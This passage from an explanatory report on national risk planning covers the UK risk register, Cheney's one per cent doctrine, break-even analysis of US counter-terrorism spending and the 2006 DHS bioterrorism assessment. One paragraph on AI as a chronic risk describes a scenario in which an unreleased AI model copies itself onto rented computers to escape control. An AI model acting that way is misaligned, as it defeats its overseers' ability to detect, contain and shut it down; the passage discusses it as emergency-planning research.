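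The government has made more progress on testing what the country can do. In autumn 2025 it held Exercise PEGASUS, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, and in March 2026 it published a new pandemic strategy. In 2026 it also assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities, with a separate team challenging the results. The assessment measures these capabilities against planning assumptions drawn from reasonable worst-case scenarios, so if the scenarios again leave out an important kind of emergency, the assessment could miss it too.

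### AI as a chronic risk

The government divides risks into acute ones, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, and chronic ones, which do gradual damage over many years. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. He said that loss-of-control scenarios were in a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

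The 2026 guide again gives AI as an example of a chronic risk. It requires departments to show how chronic risks could make acute ones worse, and notes that AI can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. None of the new risks it describes is a loss of control. The chronic category fits slow changes such as the effect of AI on jobs, but it poorly fits Mengesha and colleagues' scenario, in which an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented computers. Someone would have to detect the escape and have the legal power to shut the computers down, perhaps within hours.

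Mengesha and colleagues argue that the national assessment also excludes new AI risks because of its likelihood cut-off and short time horizon. They say the horizon is two years, though the 2026 guide allows five for accidents. The cut-off explains less than they suggest, because they also report forecasts that put some of these risks well above it. A bigger obstacle may be that departments have to estimate a likelihood at all, since AI experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. The 2019 guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry also appears to have excluded risks with too little evidence to assess.

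Their alternative is capability-based planning, in which planners imagine a wide range of emergencies and ask what the government would need to be able to do in each, rather than ranking risks by likelihood. The researchers chose loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyber attacks as their four kinds of AI emergency. To avoid near-duplicate scenarios, they varied each kind using three yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intended the harm. They then asked whether a given capability would help in each scenario, whether a government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it.

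In a trial, the researchers rated 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list. They judged that governments would need to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance, and that some loss-of-control scenarios would require as many as 12 at once. Coordination between institutions and between countries ranked near the top under most of the priority-setting rules they tried, so a government could start there before settling how likely each scenario is. But when they counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright, containing AI systems already in use ranked first and mobilising institutions ranked near the bottom. These rankings are tentative because the researchers did the rating themselves, with at most two people judging each capability.

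Planning by capability would have helped before Covid-19 only if the scenarios had included a large outbreak that contact tracing could slow. The choice of scenarios also affects which capabilities look important, even if planners give every scenario equal weight. Mengesha and colleagues cite an American list of emergency capabilities that officials derived from 15 planning scenarios. Twelve of them involved terrorism, and the list favoured the capabilities needed to counter it.

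## The one per cent rule and counter-terrorism spending after 2001

A British department can argue that a risk is too unlikely to include in the national assessment. In November 2001, two months after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, the American vice president, Dick Cheney, proposed a rule that would have made this argument very hard to win. In *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*, an extract from his book *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind (2006) writes that George Tenet, the director of the CIA, was reporting at the White House that Osama bin Laden had apparently met a Pakistani nuclear scientist in Afghanistan. Cheney replied that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were a certainty. In a PBS NewsHour interview about the book,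 also titled *The One Percent Doctrine*, Suskind read aloud a longer passage in which Cheney adds that the matter is not about "finding a preponderance of evidence".

Cheney may not have used exactly these words. A review in The Christian Science Monitor, *Has life in America gotten any safer since 9/11?*, complained that the book had too many re-created conversations, and Tenet's memoir gives a milder version. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) quotes the memoir's version, in which an analyst says he cannot rule out that al-Qaeda has a nuclear weapon, and Cheney answers that at a 1 per cent chance "you have to pursue it as if it were true". This is milder because pursuing a report may mean only sending investigators, whereas treating it as a certainty could justify a war.

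### What the rule does to the sums

Suppose a nuclear explosion in New York would cost $5 trillion and some response would halve the chance of it. If the chance is 1 per cent, the response is worth 0.01 × $5 trillion × 0.5, or $25 billion. Treating the chance as a certainty raises that to $2.5 trillion, a hundred times as much. A $500 billion response would then seem worthwhile, although it costs twenty times what it is worth. The rule inflates the least credible reports the most, since it only doubles the weight of a report that is as likely to be true as false.

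The rule also leaves out the cost of the response and any harm it does. A war to keep a bomb from terrorists might have a 1 per cent chance of helping them get one. A planner who applied the rule consistently would have to treat that as certain too, and would then have equally strong reasons to fight and not to fight.

The Designing Decisions essay *Worst Case Scenario Thinking in a Dangerous World* defends Cheney's rule as a rough form of the one Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed for planners who cannot settle on a single probability. But if officials think the probability could be anywhere from zero to 1 per cent, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule has them use 1 per cent, which makes the response worth $25 billion. It would give $2.5 trillion, as Cheney's rule does, only if officials could not rule out that the explosion was certain.

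The same essay argues, more convincingly, that an opponent who knows officials will act on a 1 per cent chance can exhaust them by planting rumours. Bin Laden boasted of something similar in 2004, when he said that two fighters raising a cloth with al-Qaeda's name on it would make American generals come running. Mueller and Stewart think he had first expected the United States to retreat after 2001 and came up with this strategy only afterwards. Even so, the rule lets an enemy do damage with little effort.

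### Schneier's objections

The security technologist Bruce Schneier criticised this way of thinking more generally in a 2010 essay, *Worst-Case Thinking*. Some of his four objections apply more strongly than others to planning against a real opponent.

His first objection was that someone who imagines the worst outcome and acts as if it were certain has done only half of a cost-benefit analysis, because they have left out the downsides of the precaution. For example, longer airport security queues led some Americans to drive short distances instead of flying. Driving is more dangerous, and Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate of 500 or more extra road deaths a year. The objection also applies to adversarial planning. Even a shopkeeper who knows exactly how a thief will respond to a new lock should not pay more for the lock than the thief could take.

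Schneier also thought that worst-case thinkers misplace the burden of proof, because they expect anyone who proposes an action to show that the worst case is impossible, which nobody can do. A planner with a specific opponent in mind can ask the narrower question of whether that opponent could carry out the attack and would prefer it to the alternatives. Evidence can change the answer, so his objection applies mainly to general pessimism with no specific opponent in mind.

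His third complaint was that people can use worst cases to support opposite policies. A nuclear power plant might melt down, but without it the country might run short of power and fall into anarchy. If the United States did not invade Iraq, Saddam Hussein might use any nuclear weapons he had, but if it did, the war might destabilise the Middle East. Many political speeches do use worst cases this way, but the argument works only when the speaker leaves out the worst cases of the other options. The complaint applies less to the maximin rule, which compares the worst outcome of every option, including doing nothing.

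Finally, Schneier said that worst-case thinking "validates ignorance", because people fill the gaps in their knowledge with whatever they can imagine. A real opponent does not remove this problem and may make it worse. Lin (2012), in *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace*, explains why intelligence analysts exaggerate most when they know least. They assume that the enemy has every weapon it could possibly have and will make no mistakes, but that their own side will perform about as well as usual, so two evenly matched sides always look uneven. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson said that satellite photographs had shown American guesses about enemy missiles to be far off, and that the country had been building things it did not need.

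### Probability neglect and a narrower rule for catastrophes

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, offers a psychological explanation for the appeal of worst cases. When people feel strong emotions about an outcome, they concentrate on how bad it is and give too little thought to how likely it is. They may then treat a 1 per cent chance of harm almost like a 99 per cent chance, which he considers not fully rational. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, report two experiments that support him. In one, when cancer from arsenic in drinking water was described vividly, people were willing to pay the same amount to remove the risk even when it was ten times higher. In the other, people demanded the same payment to accept a painful but harmless electric shock whether the chance of the shock was 1 per cent or 100 per cent.

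Sunstein says in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003) that terrorists have a working knowledge of probability neglect and use it to produce far more fear than the likely harm would justify. The neglect therefore matters even to planners who think carefully about their opponent, because frightening people is one of the opponent's aims.

Officials can neglect probability without feeling any emotion. Mueller and Stewart describe a scoring system that the US Department of Homeland Security frequently used to choose which sites to protect. It added up to 80 points for a site's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack to up to 20 points for the likelihood of one. A site with 70 points for vulnerability and consequences would outrank one with 40, even if the first had no chance of being attacked and the second was certain to be. If the system had multiplied likelihood by loss instead,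 the first site would have scored zero.

Sunstein accepts worst-case planning in some circumstances. A footnote to his 2002 essay says that people who cannot assign probabilities might do well to focus on the worst case. His book *Laws of Fear* (2005) develops this into an "anti-catastrophe principle", under which governments may take precautions against catastrophic harm even when they cannot say how likely it is. They must still look for the cheapest effective precaution and make sure it does not create a comparable danger. The news from Afghanistan in 2001 might well have justified precautions under this principle, because the possible harm was enormous and its probability was unclear. But the principle would also have required officials to consider the costs and dangers of each response, which Cheney's rule does not.

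*Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) criticises the book for treating public fears as errors that experts should correct. It argues that people's views of risk reflect their cultural values. This is a reasonable objection to letting experts decide how much a death from terrorism matters compared with a death on the road. A planner can take those values into account by assigning a larger loss to deaths from terrorism, but cannot use them to estimate how likely an attack is.

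### The break-even probability

Planners often cannot estimate the likelihood of an attack. They can still calculate how likely it would have to be for a measure to pay for itself. Suppose that without the measure, attacks causing a loss $L$ would happen $p$ times a year on average, and that the measure removes a share $r$ of the risk. Its yearly benefit is $pLr$. If it costs $C$ a year, benefit and cost are equal when

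$$p^* = \frac{C}{Lr}.$$

This is the break-even probability, the likelihood of harm above which a protective measure is worth its cost. A result above one is the number of attacks per year needed to justify the measure. The results below are for a measure that costs 1 billion a year and removes half the risk.

| Loss from one attack | Attacks needed to justify the measure |
|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1 in 5 years |
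| 100 billion | 1 in 50 years |
| 1,000 billion | 1 in 500 years |

The measure is the same in every row, so an official who chooses the scenario can largely decide whether the measure looks worthwhile. A defender of the measure will talk about the 1,000-billion attack, and a critic about the 10-billion one. The formula at least makes clear what each must show. The defender needs reasons to think that an attack costing 1,000 billion would happen at least once every 500 years, and that the measure would prevent half of such attacks. Success against smaller attacks doesn't establish the second point, since guards who stop half of all bombings at shopping centres may do nothing about a nuclear weapon in a shipping container.

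### What the United States got for $75 billion a year

Mueller and Stewart applied the formula to American spending on domestic security. They estimated that this spending was $75 billion a year higher in 2009 than in 2001, after inflation. Of the increase, $50 billion was federal homeland security spending, $15 billion was intelligence spending and $10 billion came from states and cities. They left out the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, spending by private companies and the time passengers lost in queues.

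In 2011 Mueller and Stewart assumed that the security measures in place before the attacks, together with greater public alertness afterwards, removed 50 per cent of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45 per cent. On those assumptions, the money was well spent only if the country would have suffered 1,667 attacks a year, each costing $100 million, without any security measures. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) raised the new spending's share to 50 per cent and lowered the share for earlier measures and public alertness to 45. It considered the FBI's counter-terrorism work separately, assuming that this work cost $3 billion a year and removed 90 per cent of the risk. The table gives the number of attacks that would have to occur without any security measures for the money to be well spent.

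| Type of attack | Loss | To justify the $75 billion increase | To justify the FBI's $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year | about 7 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year | 2 in 3 years |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 3 in 4 years | 1 in 60 years |
| Nuclear bomb in central New York | $5 trillion | 1 in 33 years | 1 in 1,500 years |

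They concluded that the overall increase had been too large, though they thought some people might find the case for the FBI plausible. Among individual measures, they found that strengthened cockpit doors appear to be worth the money but air marshals do not.

Cheney's 1 per cent would not justify the new spending even if it had been the yearly chance of an explosion in New York. On the 2011 assumptions, the spending would then be worth $22.5 billion a year, less than a third of its cost. His figure was only the chance that scientists were helping al-Qaeda develop a weapon, which the group would still have had to finish, bring into the country and set off.

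Most of these assumptions favour the spending, as Mueller and Stewart intended, but some do not. Mueller and Stewart value a life at the usual $6 million to $7 million, although a study for the Department of Homeland Security recommended doubling this for terrorism. They also exclude the cost of any wars that an attack might provoke. If each attack like that of 2001 led to a war costing $3 trillion, and such attacks would otherwise occur once every 21 years, the $75 billion would pay for itself by preventing half of them. Mueller and Stewart reply that a government worried about overreacting should restrain itself, and that after 2001 the United States paid for both the security and the wars. That is good advice for a president, but it is less helpful to a security agency, whose staff cannot decide how a future president will react.

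A later calculation in *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (Cato Institute, 2017) counts only deaths. If a life is valued at $15 million, the $72 billion of federal counter-terrorism spending in 2016 would have had to prevent about 4,800 deaths a year to cover its cost, whereas Islamist terrorists had killed about seven people a year in the country since the 2001 attacks. Counting only deaths makes the gap look wider than it is, because deaths accounted for only about a tenth of the $200 billion in losses that Mueller and Stewart attribute to the 2001 attacks. Most of the rest was physical damage and lost economic output.

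### Few attacks, or many prevented?

The break-even calculation starts from the number of attacks that would happen without any security, so it already allows for the argument, open to defenders of the spending, that there have been few attacks because the spending worked. The remaining question is whether terrorists would have tried that often.

The record makes this very hard to believe for attacks of moderate size. If 300 Boston-sized attacks a year would have occurred without security, and all the measures together stopped 95 per cent of them, 15 a year would still have succeeded, or 180 in the twelve years after 2001. Mueller and Stewart count only Boston at that level of loss. The same calculation gives 18 London-sized attacks, and there were none. Mueller and Stewart found 54 cases of Islamist plots or attacks in the United States over the period, which killed 19 people. Many of the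 plotters had modest plans, such as throwing a grenade into a rubbish bin at a shopping centre.

The record is much less informative about attacks on the scale of 2001. If there would be three every four years without any security, and security stops 95 per cent of them, the expected number in twelve years is about 0.45 and the chance of seeing none is 64 per cent. Their absence is therefore no evidence that the money was wasted. The years before 2001 are more useful. If the older measures stopped at most 45 per cent of attacks, the country should have suffered about four on that scale in the decade ending in 2001, but it suffered one. A growing threat could explain the difference, but only if it grew a great deal.

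Mueller and Stewart doubt that the authorities foiled large plots and kept them secret, because police agencies have usually been eager to publicise their successes. Dana Priest of the *Washington Post* asked officials to describe such plots, even in general terms, and got no descriptions. There also seem to have been few plots in the months after the 2001 attacks, before most of the new security was in place. The FBI has estimated that only one terrorism case in four leads to terrorism charges, so some plotters may have gone to prison for lesser offences. But none of those released after short sentences appears among the 54 cases.

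Insurance prices also suggest a low risk. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a property worth $303 million was $9,541, which implies a yearly chance of destruction below 1 in 30,000. The government's agreement to share insurers' losses from terrorism weakens this evidence, because it helped to keep premiums down.

### Attackers who choose another target

A terrorist who finds one building guarded can attack another instead. Jackson (2007), in *Assessing the Benefits of Homeland Security Efforts Deployed Against a Dynamic Terrorist Threat*, warns that violent groups change their behaviour when defences threaten or limit them, so planners should not treat the risk as fixed. This objection applies only to planning against adversaries.

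For most guarded sites, attackers' ability to switch targets is an argument for spending less, even if past attacks understate what a flexible enemy could do. Suppose guards would stop half the attacks on a building, but half of the attackers they stop would go on to do equal damage elsewhere. The guards then remove only a quarter of the risk to the country, rather than half, so the break-even probability doubles. Mueller and Stewart note that plotters against the American military have typically chosen recruiting offices in cities over well-defended bases. Switching reduces the benefit of FBI investigations less, since investigators can follow a suspect from one target to the next.

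Attackers sometimes change methods for reasons unrelated to defences. James Loy, a former deputy secretary of homeland security, claimed that terrorists turned to shoe bombs because airlines had strengthened their cockpit doors. Mueller and Stewart point out that few planes had the new doors in December 2001, when a passenger tried to set off a shoe bomb, and that a cockpit door does not protect a plane from a bomb. To estimate how much switching methods reduces the value of a defence, a planner needs a model of what attackers want and can do. American officials tried to build such a model for bioterrorism a few years later.

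### When rare extremes dominate the average

The hardest objection for Mueller and Stewart to answer comes from climate economics. Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) examines losses with a fat tail, meaning that very large losses are rare but their probability falls slowly as they get larger. He argued that limited data make tails fatter, because analysts who have never seen an extreme event cannot be sure how rare it is, and this doubt raises the probability they should give it. In his model the expected harm can become infinite, because an extra dollar becomes ever more valuable as people approach having nothing.

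A hypothetical example shows how this could affect counter-terrorism. Suppose that attacks ten times as costly are only five times as rare.

| Loss from one attack | Frequency | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 in 10 years | 0.1 billion |
| 10 billion | 1 in 50 years | 0.2 billion |
| 100 billion | 1 in 250 years | 0.4 billion |
| 1,000 billion | 1 in 1,250 years | 0.8 billion |
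| 10,000 billion | 1 in 6,250 years | 1.6 billion |

Each row contributes twice as much as the one above. A measure that costs 1 billion a year and halves every risk is justified only if the total expected loss is at least 2 billion. The first four rows add up to 1.5 billion, so the measure passes only when the fifth row, an attack far beyond anything on record, brings the total to 3.1 billion. Fat tails can occur without an opponent, so the argument applies to pandemics and the climate as much as to terrorism.

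Other economists replied that Weitzman's infinite expected harm comes from his assumptions about extreme poverty. William Nordhaus, in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), showed that the result holds only under special conditions, including that the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption falls to zero. Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), set a limit on that value, which makes the expected harm finite. A thin-tailed risk can then sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Weitzman had accepted that there must be some limit, but observed that the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst puts it. The result in the table also depends on whether the planner stops at 1,000 billion or 10,000 billion, so much of the difficulty remains even after a limit removes the infinity.

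Mueller and Stewart's answer to extreme scenarios is more useful in practice. They say that anyone who thinks nuclear terrorism is dangerously likely should spend money on preventing it, not tens of billions a year on general protection. Suppose the measure in the example removes half the risk from the four smaller kinds of attack but only 1 per cent of the risk from the largest. Its benefit is then about 0.77 billion a year, which is again less than its cost, even with the fat tail included.

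The same reasoning supports the milder rule in Tenet's memoir. If an investigation costing $100 million halved a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $5 trillion explosion, it would save $250 million on average. Officials could have justified pursuing the Pakistani scientists on those odds without treating the threat as certain.

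## The 2006 US bioterrorism risk assessment: an attacker treated as chance

A break-even calculation lets officials judge one measure without estimating how likely an attack is, but it helps less when they have to decide which of many possible attacks to prepare for first. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) faced that problem after April 2004, when a presidential directive required it to assess biological threats every two years to guide biodefence spending. Its first assessment, in 2006, ranked 28 biological agents by risk. Critics objected that the analysts had treated terrorists' decisions as chance events, like storms or equipment failures.

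### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The department's contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, built the assessment around an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step into the possible next events. Engineers use such trees to study reactor accidents. For example, a pump works or fails, then a backup pump starts or doesn't. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of the whole sequence.

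Many of the steps in the bioterrorism tree were choices made by the terrorists. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes sequences that began with the decision to attack, continued with the choice of a target and an agent and the effort to obtain the agent, and ended with the harm done. Dozens of experts estimated the probabilities, including those of the terrorists' choices, and computer models estimated the harm. Analysts then combined the probabilities and the harm for each agent and reported its risk as a share of the total.

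A simpler version of this calculation is a formula that the department also used:

$$\text{risk} = \text{threat} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{consequence}.$$

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss. An attack with a 2 per cent chance of occurring in a year, a 50 per cent chance of success and a toll of 10,000 lives has a risk of 100 deaths a year. An attack that cannot happen has a risk of zero, whereas it could still score points under the system that Mueller and Stewart criticised, in which officials added points for likelihood to points for vulnerability and consequences.

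However, threat may depend on the other two factors. Suppose a new defence halves the vulnerability in this example. The risk falls to 50 deaths a year if the threat stays at 2 per cent, as it would for a storm. But terrorists may switch targets, and an analyst cannot use the formula to calculate how far this would lower the threat here and raise it elsewhere.

### The National Research Council's criticism

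The department had asked the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, to review its method. The review committee's final report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), listed mathematical mistakes and models far more detailed than the data could support. It also objected to how the experts had handled terrorists' choices. The committee thought the probabilities of those choices should be outputs of the analysis rather than inputs. It recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected these faults.

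Parnell and four other committee members illustrated the problem with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Before that day, experts would have given low probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as its target and planes as its weapon. Multiplying those probabilities by the number of deaths would have produced a figure so small that the risk looked insignificant.

This example is weaker than it looks, because a low probability for one particular plot is reasonable when terrorists have thousands to choose from, and the total across all plots can still be large. The committee's better argument was that terrorists consider the consequences when they choose a plot. Terrorists who want to kill as many people as possible will prefer the deadlier of two equally easy plots, so experts should not estimate a plot's probability separately from its death toll.

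The committee proposed several replacements in a chapter of its report, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (National Academies Press). The cheapest was red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to win. This can expose weaknesses that officials have overlooked, but officials cannot use it to determine which of two defences is better value for money. Another proposal kept the event tree but assumed that terrorists, whenever they have a decision to make, choose the branch with the greatest expected damage.

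A third proposal followed the order in which the two sides act. The government first buys a set of defences $d$, the attacker sees them and chooses an attack $a$, and the government then responds with measures $m$ that its earlier purchases make possible. For example, it can hand out a vaccine only if it has already stocked one. If $D(d,a)$ is the expected damage before the response and $M(d,a,m)$ is the damage that the response prevents, the government solves

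$$\min_d\,\max_a\,\min_m\,\big[D(d,a) - M(d,a,m)\big].$$

The committee assumed that the attacker sees $d$, because defences on this scale are too large to hide. But the government may be able to conceal how well it can respond, and the committee thought concealment could be worthwhile if it changed which attack looks best to the attacker.

The fourth proposal used game theory and allowed for uncertainty about the damage. Analysts would randomly generate many possible tables of losses, solve the game for each, and count how often each choice was best. Officials would then be less likely to overlook a threat almost as serious as the top-ranked one.

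The committee admitted that its third model was "very conservative", because the government must protect against the worst possible set of attacks. It argued, correctly, that terrorists with some other aim would do less damage than the model predicts. The prediction is therefore a safe upper limit on damage, but a government that plans by it may still buy the wrong defences.

### The department's reply

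In a technical reply to a draft of the report, DHS (2008) denied that its experts had ignored the fact that terrorists are intelligent. It said that intelligence analysts had considered what terrorists want, and what consequences they might expect, before giving a probability. One committee member, Stephen Pollock, had accepted at a meeting in February 2007 that analysts could do this. The reply is reasonable if officials only want to know how large the risk is today. It does not help them choose a defence, because an analyst's probability for today's defences may be wrong once the government has bought new ones.

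The department also argued that the committee's alternatives amounted to "worst-case based planning", because they assumed that terrorists know which early choices will eventually cause the most harm. The government itself could not always predict this after years of modelling. The department added that terrorists' choices depend on the harm they expect to cause, and that it had no data on those expectations. This is a serious objection to assuming that terrorists always find the most damaging attack, but a weaker defence of the 2006 method, because estimating how likely terrorists are to choose an attack also requires some idea of what they expect from it.

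DHS cited a simpler analysis it had run in parallel to show that its results were robust. That analysis confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the priorities, which is some evidence that the ranking did not depend on the details of the event tree. The agreement reveals little about how terrorists would react to a new defence, because both methods could agree about current risks and still miss that reaction. DHS found only one real mistake among the alleged mathematical errors, and said that it did not affect the ranking because it changed every agent's risk by the same factor.

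The department had also asked two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, to poll other experts and review the literature. They found that specialists disagreed about whether analysts should estimate probabilities for terrorists' decisions. In 2010 they and three colleagues, including Steven Bennett, who had managed the department's assessment, defended the practice in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They argued that every probability is a judgement conditional on what we know now, and that probabilities of attacks are not fundamentally different in this respect from those of natural disasters or engineering failures.

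Ezell and colleagues are right that an analyst can give a probability for a terrorist's decision without believing that the terrorist decides at random. A doctor can likewise say that a patient has a 30 per cent chance of being pregnant, although the patient either is or isn't. The harder problem for their position is that the attacker will act on a different set of facts from the one the defender knows.

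### An attacker who can find out more

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered Ezell and colleagues with a small example. Gerald Brown was not neutral, since he had sat on the committee and helped develop its third proposal, but readers can check the example's arithmetic themselves.

An attacker can carry out attack A or attack B, but not both. Both sides know that A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6. A successful attack kills 1 million people if there is no defence. The defender can either protect heavily against one attack, which cuts the deaths from that attack to 100,000 if it succeeds, or protect lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack of either kind to 200,000. The attacker only wants his attack to succeed, so he chooses the one more likely to succeed.

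According to the published odds, the attacker will choose B. A defender who plans by those odds spends the whole budget defending against B and expects 0.6 × 100,000 = 60,000 deaths. Splitting the budget would lead to 120,000 deaths.

Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it will, and he carries it out. With probability 0.4 he learns that it won't, and he tries A instead, which succeeds three times in ten. Defending against B alone saves 900,000 lives when he uses B and none when he uses A, so it saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 on average. Splitting the budget saves 800,000 lives whenever either attack succeeds, which comes to

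$$0.6 \times 800{,}000 + 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 800{,}000 = 576{,}000.$$

The split defence is now better by 36,000 lives because the attacker has learned more, even though the defender has learned nothing new about either attack. Weaker research would not have this effect. If the attacker could only revise B's chances to 0.4 or 0.8, and A's to 0.25 or 0.35, he would choose B whatever he found, and the defender should concentrate on B.

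Brown and Cox add a case in which the attacker can check both plans and prefers A if both would work. He then carries out A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and otherwise does not attack. The table gives the expected deaths for each defence.

| Defence | No useful research | Research on B | Research on both | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against A only | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
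| Against B only | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Against both, lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who does not know what the attacker can find out cannot tell which column applies. Brown and Cox recommend treating the three pairs of attack probabilities as an uncertainty set and choosing the defence whose worst-case expected loss is lowest. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, and here it favours the split defence. The set is easier to justify than most because each pair of probabilities follows from a specific assumption about what the attacker can learn.

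Brown and Cox also suggest that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, since he then sometimes decides not to attack. Their own figures contradict this if risk means expected deaths. Without any defence, the fully informed attacker kills 720,000 people on average, compared with 600,000 for the uninformed one, because he never fails when he attacks, although he attacks less often.

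The defence does not influence the attacker in this example, because he does not care how many people die. If he wanted to kill as many people as possible and could see the defence, splitting the defence would be best even if he could do no research. A heavy defence against B would lead him to switch to A, causing 300,000 expected deaths, while his best attack against the split defence would cause 120,000.

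### Rankings that change what they rank

An analyst's results can change what an attacker does if he learns of them. Suppose experts rank five attacks from most to least likely, and a terrorist sees the list. He avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they seem too hard, so he chooses the third. The ranking is now wrong because he saw it, since the attacks at the top have no chance of happening. Another terrorist, unsure what will work, may copy whichever attack the experts consider most likely to succeed. The ranking then proves right because he followed it, and a random order would have been just as accurate.

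The department kept most of its 2006 assessment secret, which limits this problem but does not remove it, because terrorists can guess at the ranking from what the government buys.

Past attacks can also mislead analysts, even when attackers do not react to any ranking. Brown and Cox illustrate this with hypothetical records for two methods of attack, used by elite and ordinary terrorists.

| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
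|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed more often with Method 2. Method 1 looks more dangerous overall only because the elite attackers nearly always used it. A defender who has only the bottom row will conclude that he is about four times as vulnerable to Method 1 and strengthen his defences against it. If the new defences push everyone to Method 2 and each group keeps its success rate with that method, the share of attacks that succeed rises from 29 per cent to about 49 per cent, even though the defender's figure for vulnerability was accurate.

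### Concentrating against storms, spreading against attackers

The split defence in Brown and Cox's example reflects a more general result. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) studied how to divide a limited budget between sites when each extra sum spent at a site reduces the damage there by the same amount. They found that a defender should concentrate spending where it does the most good if the threat is random, but spread it to lower the damage at the most vulnerable sites if the attacker is strategic. Both approaches differ from the common practice of funding each site in proportion to its risk.

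Two hypothetical ports show why. A disaster would cost 100 million at North port and 80 million at South port, and each million spent at a port reduces its loss by 5 million. The government has 12 million to spend. If the danger is a storm, with a yearly chance of 2 per cent at North and 5 per cent at South, each million spent saves on average 0.25 million a year at South but only 0.1 million at North, so all the money should go to South. But an attacker would then strike North, where the loss would still be 100 million. To limit the damage an attacker can do, the government should spend 8 million at North and 4 million at South, which leaves 60 million at risk at each port. The figures below are in millions.

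| Spending at North and South | Remaining loss at North and South | Expected yearly loss from storms | Loss if an attacker chooses the port |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 12 | 100 and 20 | 3.0 | 100 |
| 4 and 8 (in proportion to risk) | 80 and 40 | 3.6 | 80 |
| 8 and 4 | 60 and 60 | 4.2 | 60 |

Being more pessimistic about both ports does not change which plan is best. If the government doubles both storm probabilities to be safe, the expected losses become 6.0, 7.2 and 8.4, and spending everything at South is still best. The higher estimates may justify a bigger budget, but they do not justify moving any of it to North. Against an attacker, the order of the plans reverses, and spending everything at South becomes the worst. A government with only one team of guards can spread its protection by choosing at random which port to guard.

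An opponent also makes it harder to decide how much to spend in total. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) models an attacker who can respond to stronger defences in two ways. He may put in less effort because attacking has become less worthwhile, in which case the defences are worth more than they seem. Or he may put in more effort to make up for his lower chance of success, in which case they are worth less, and the money may be better spent on protection against natural disasters. Zhuang and Bier present this as a qualitative insight and do not expect officials to base particular decisions on the model, because its inputs are hard to estimate.

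### What changed afterwards

In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (October 2008), DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later assessments. Its 2008 update already covered more kinds of harm, including indirect economic losses and damage to agriculture, and the department had planned further work on models of terrorists' decisions. Parnell and colleagues replied that none of the changes in the 2008 update would have altered the committee's judgement. In 2011 Brown and Cox reported that the department was still promoting probabilistic risk assessment and requiring grant applicants to submit a matrix of threats and consequences. The American armed forces had gone further. By 2008 Brown and his colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School had built more than a hundred prototype models in which an attacker responds to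 a defence, or a defender to an attack.

Researchers also developed a compromise called adversarial risk analysis, in which the defender derives the probability of each attack from an uncertain model of the attacker. Rios and Rios Insua criticise ordinary game theory in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* for assuming each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, which terrorists try to hide. They also agree with Brown and Cox that analysts should not treat terrorists' actions like random failures.

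Their defender begins by describing what she thinks the attacker wants and believes, using ranges where she is unsure. She draws one possible attacker from these ranges, works out which attack would suit him best, and repeats this many times. If $U(a)$ is the attacker's expected benefit from attack $a$, which is uncertain from her point of view, the probability she gives to that attack is

$$\pi(a) = \Pr\big[\,U(a) \ge U(a') \text{ for every other attack } a'\,\big].$$

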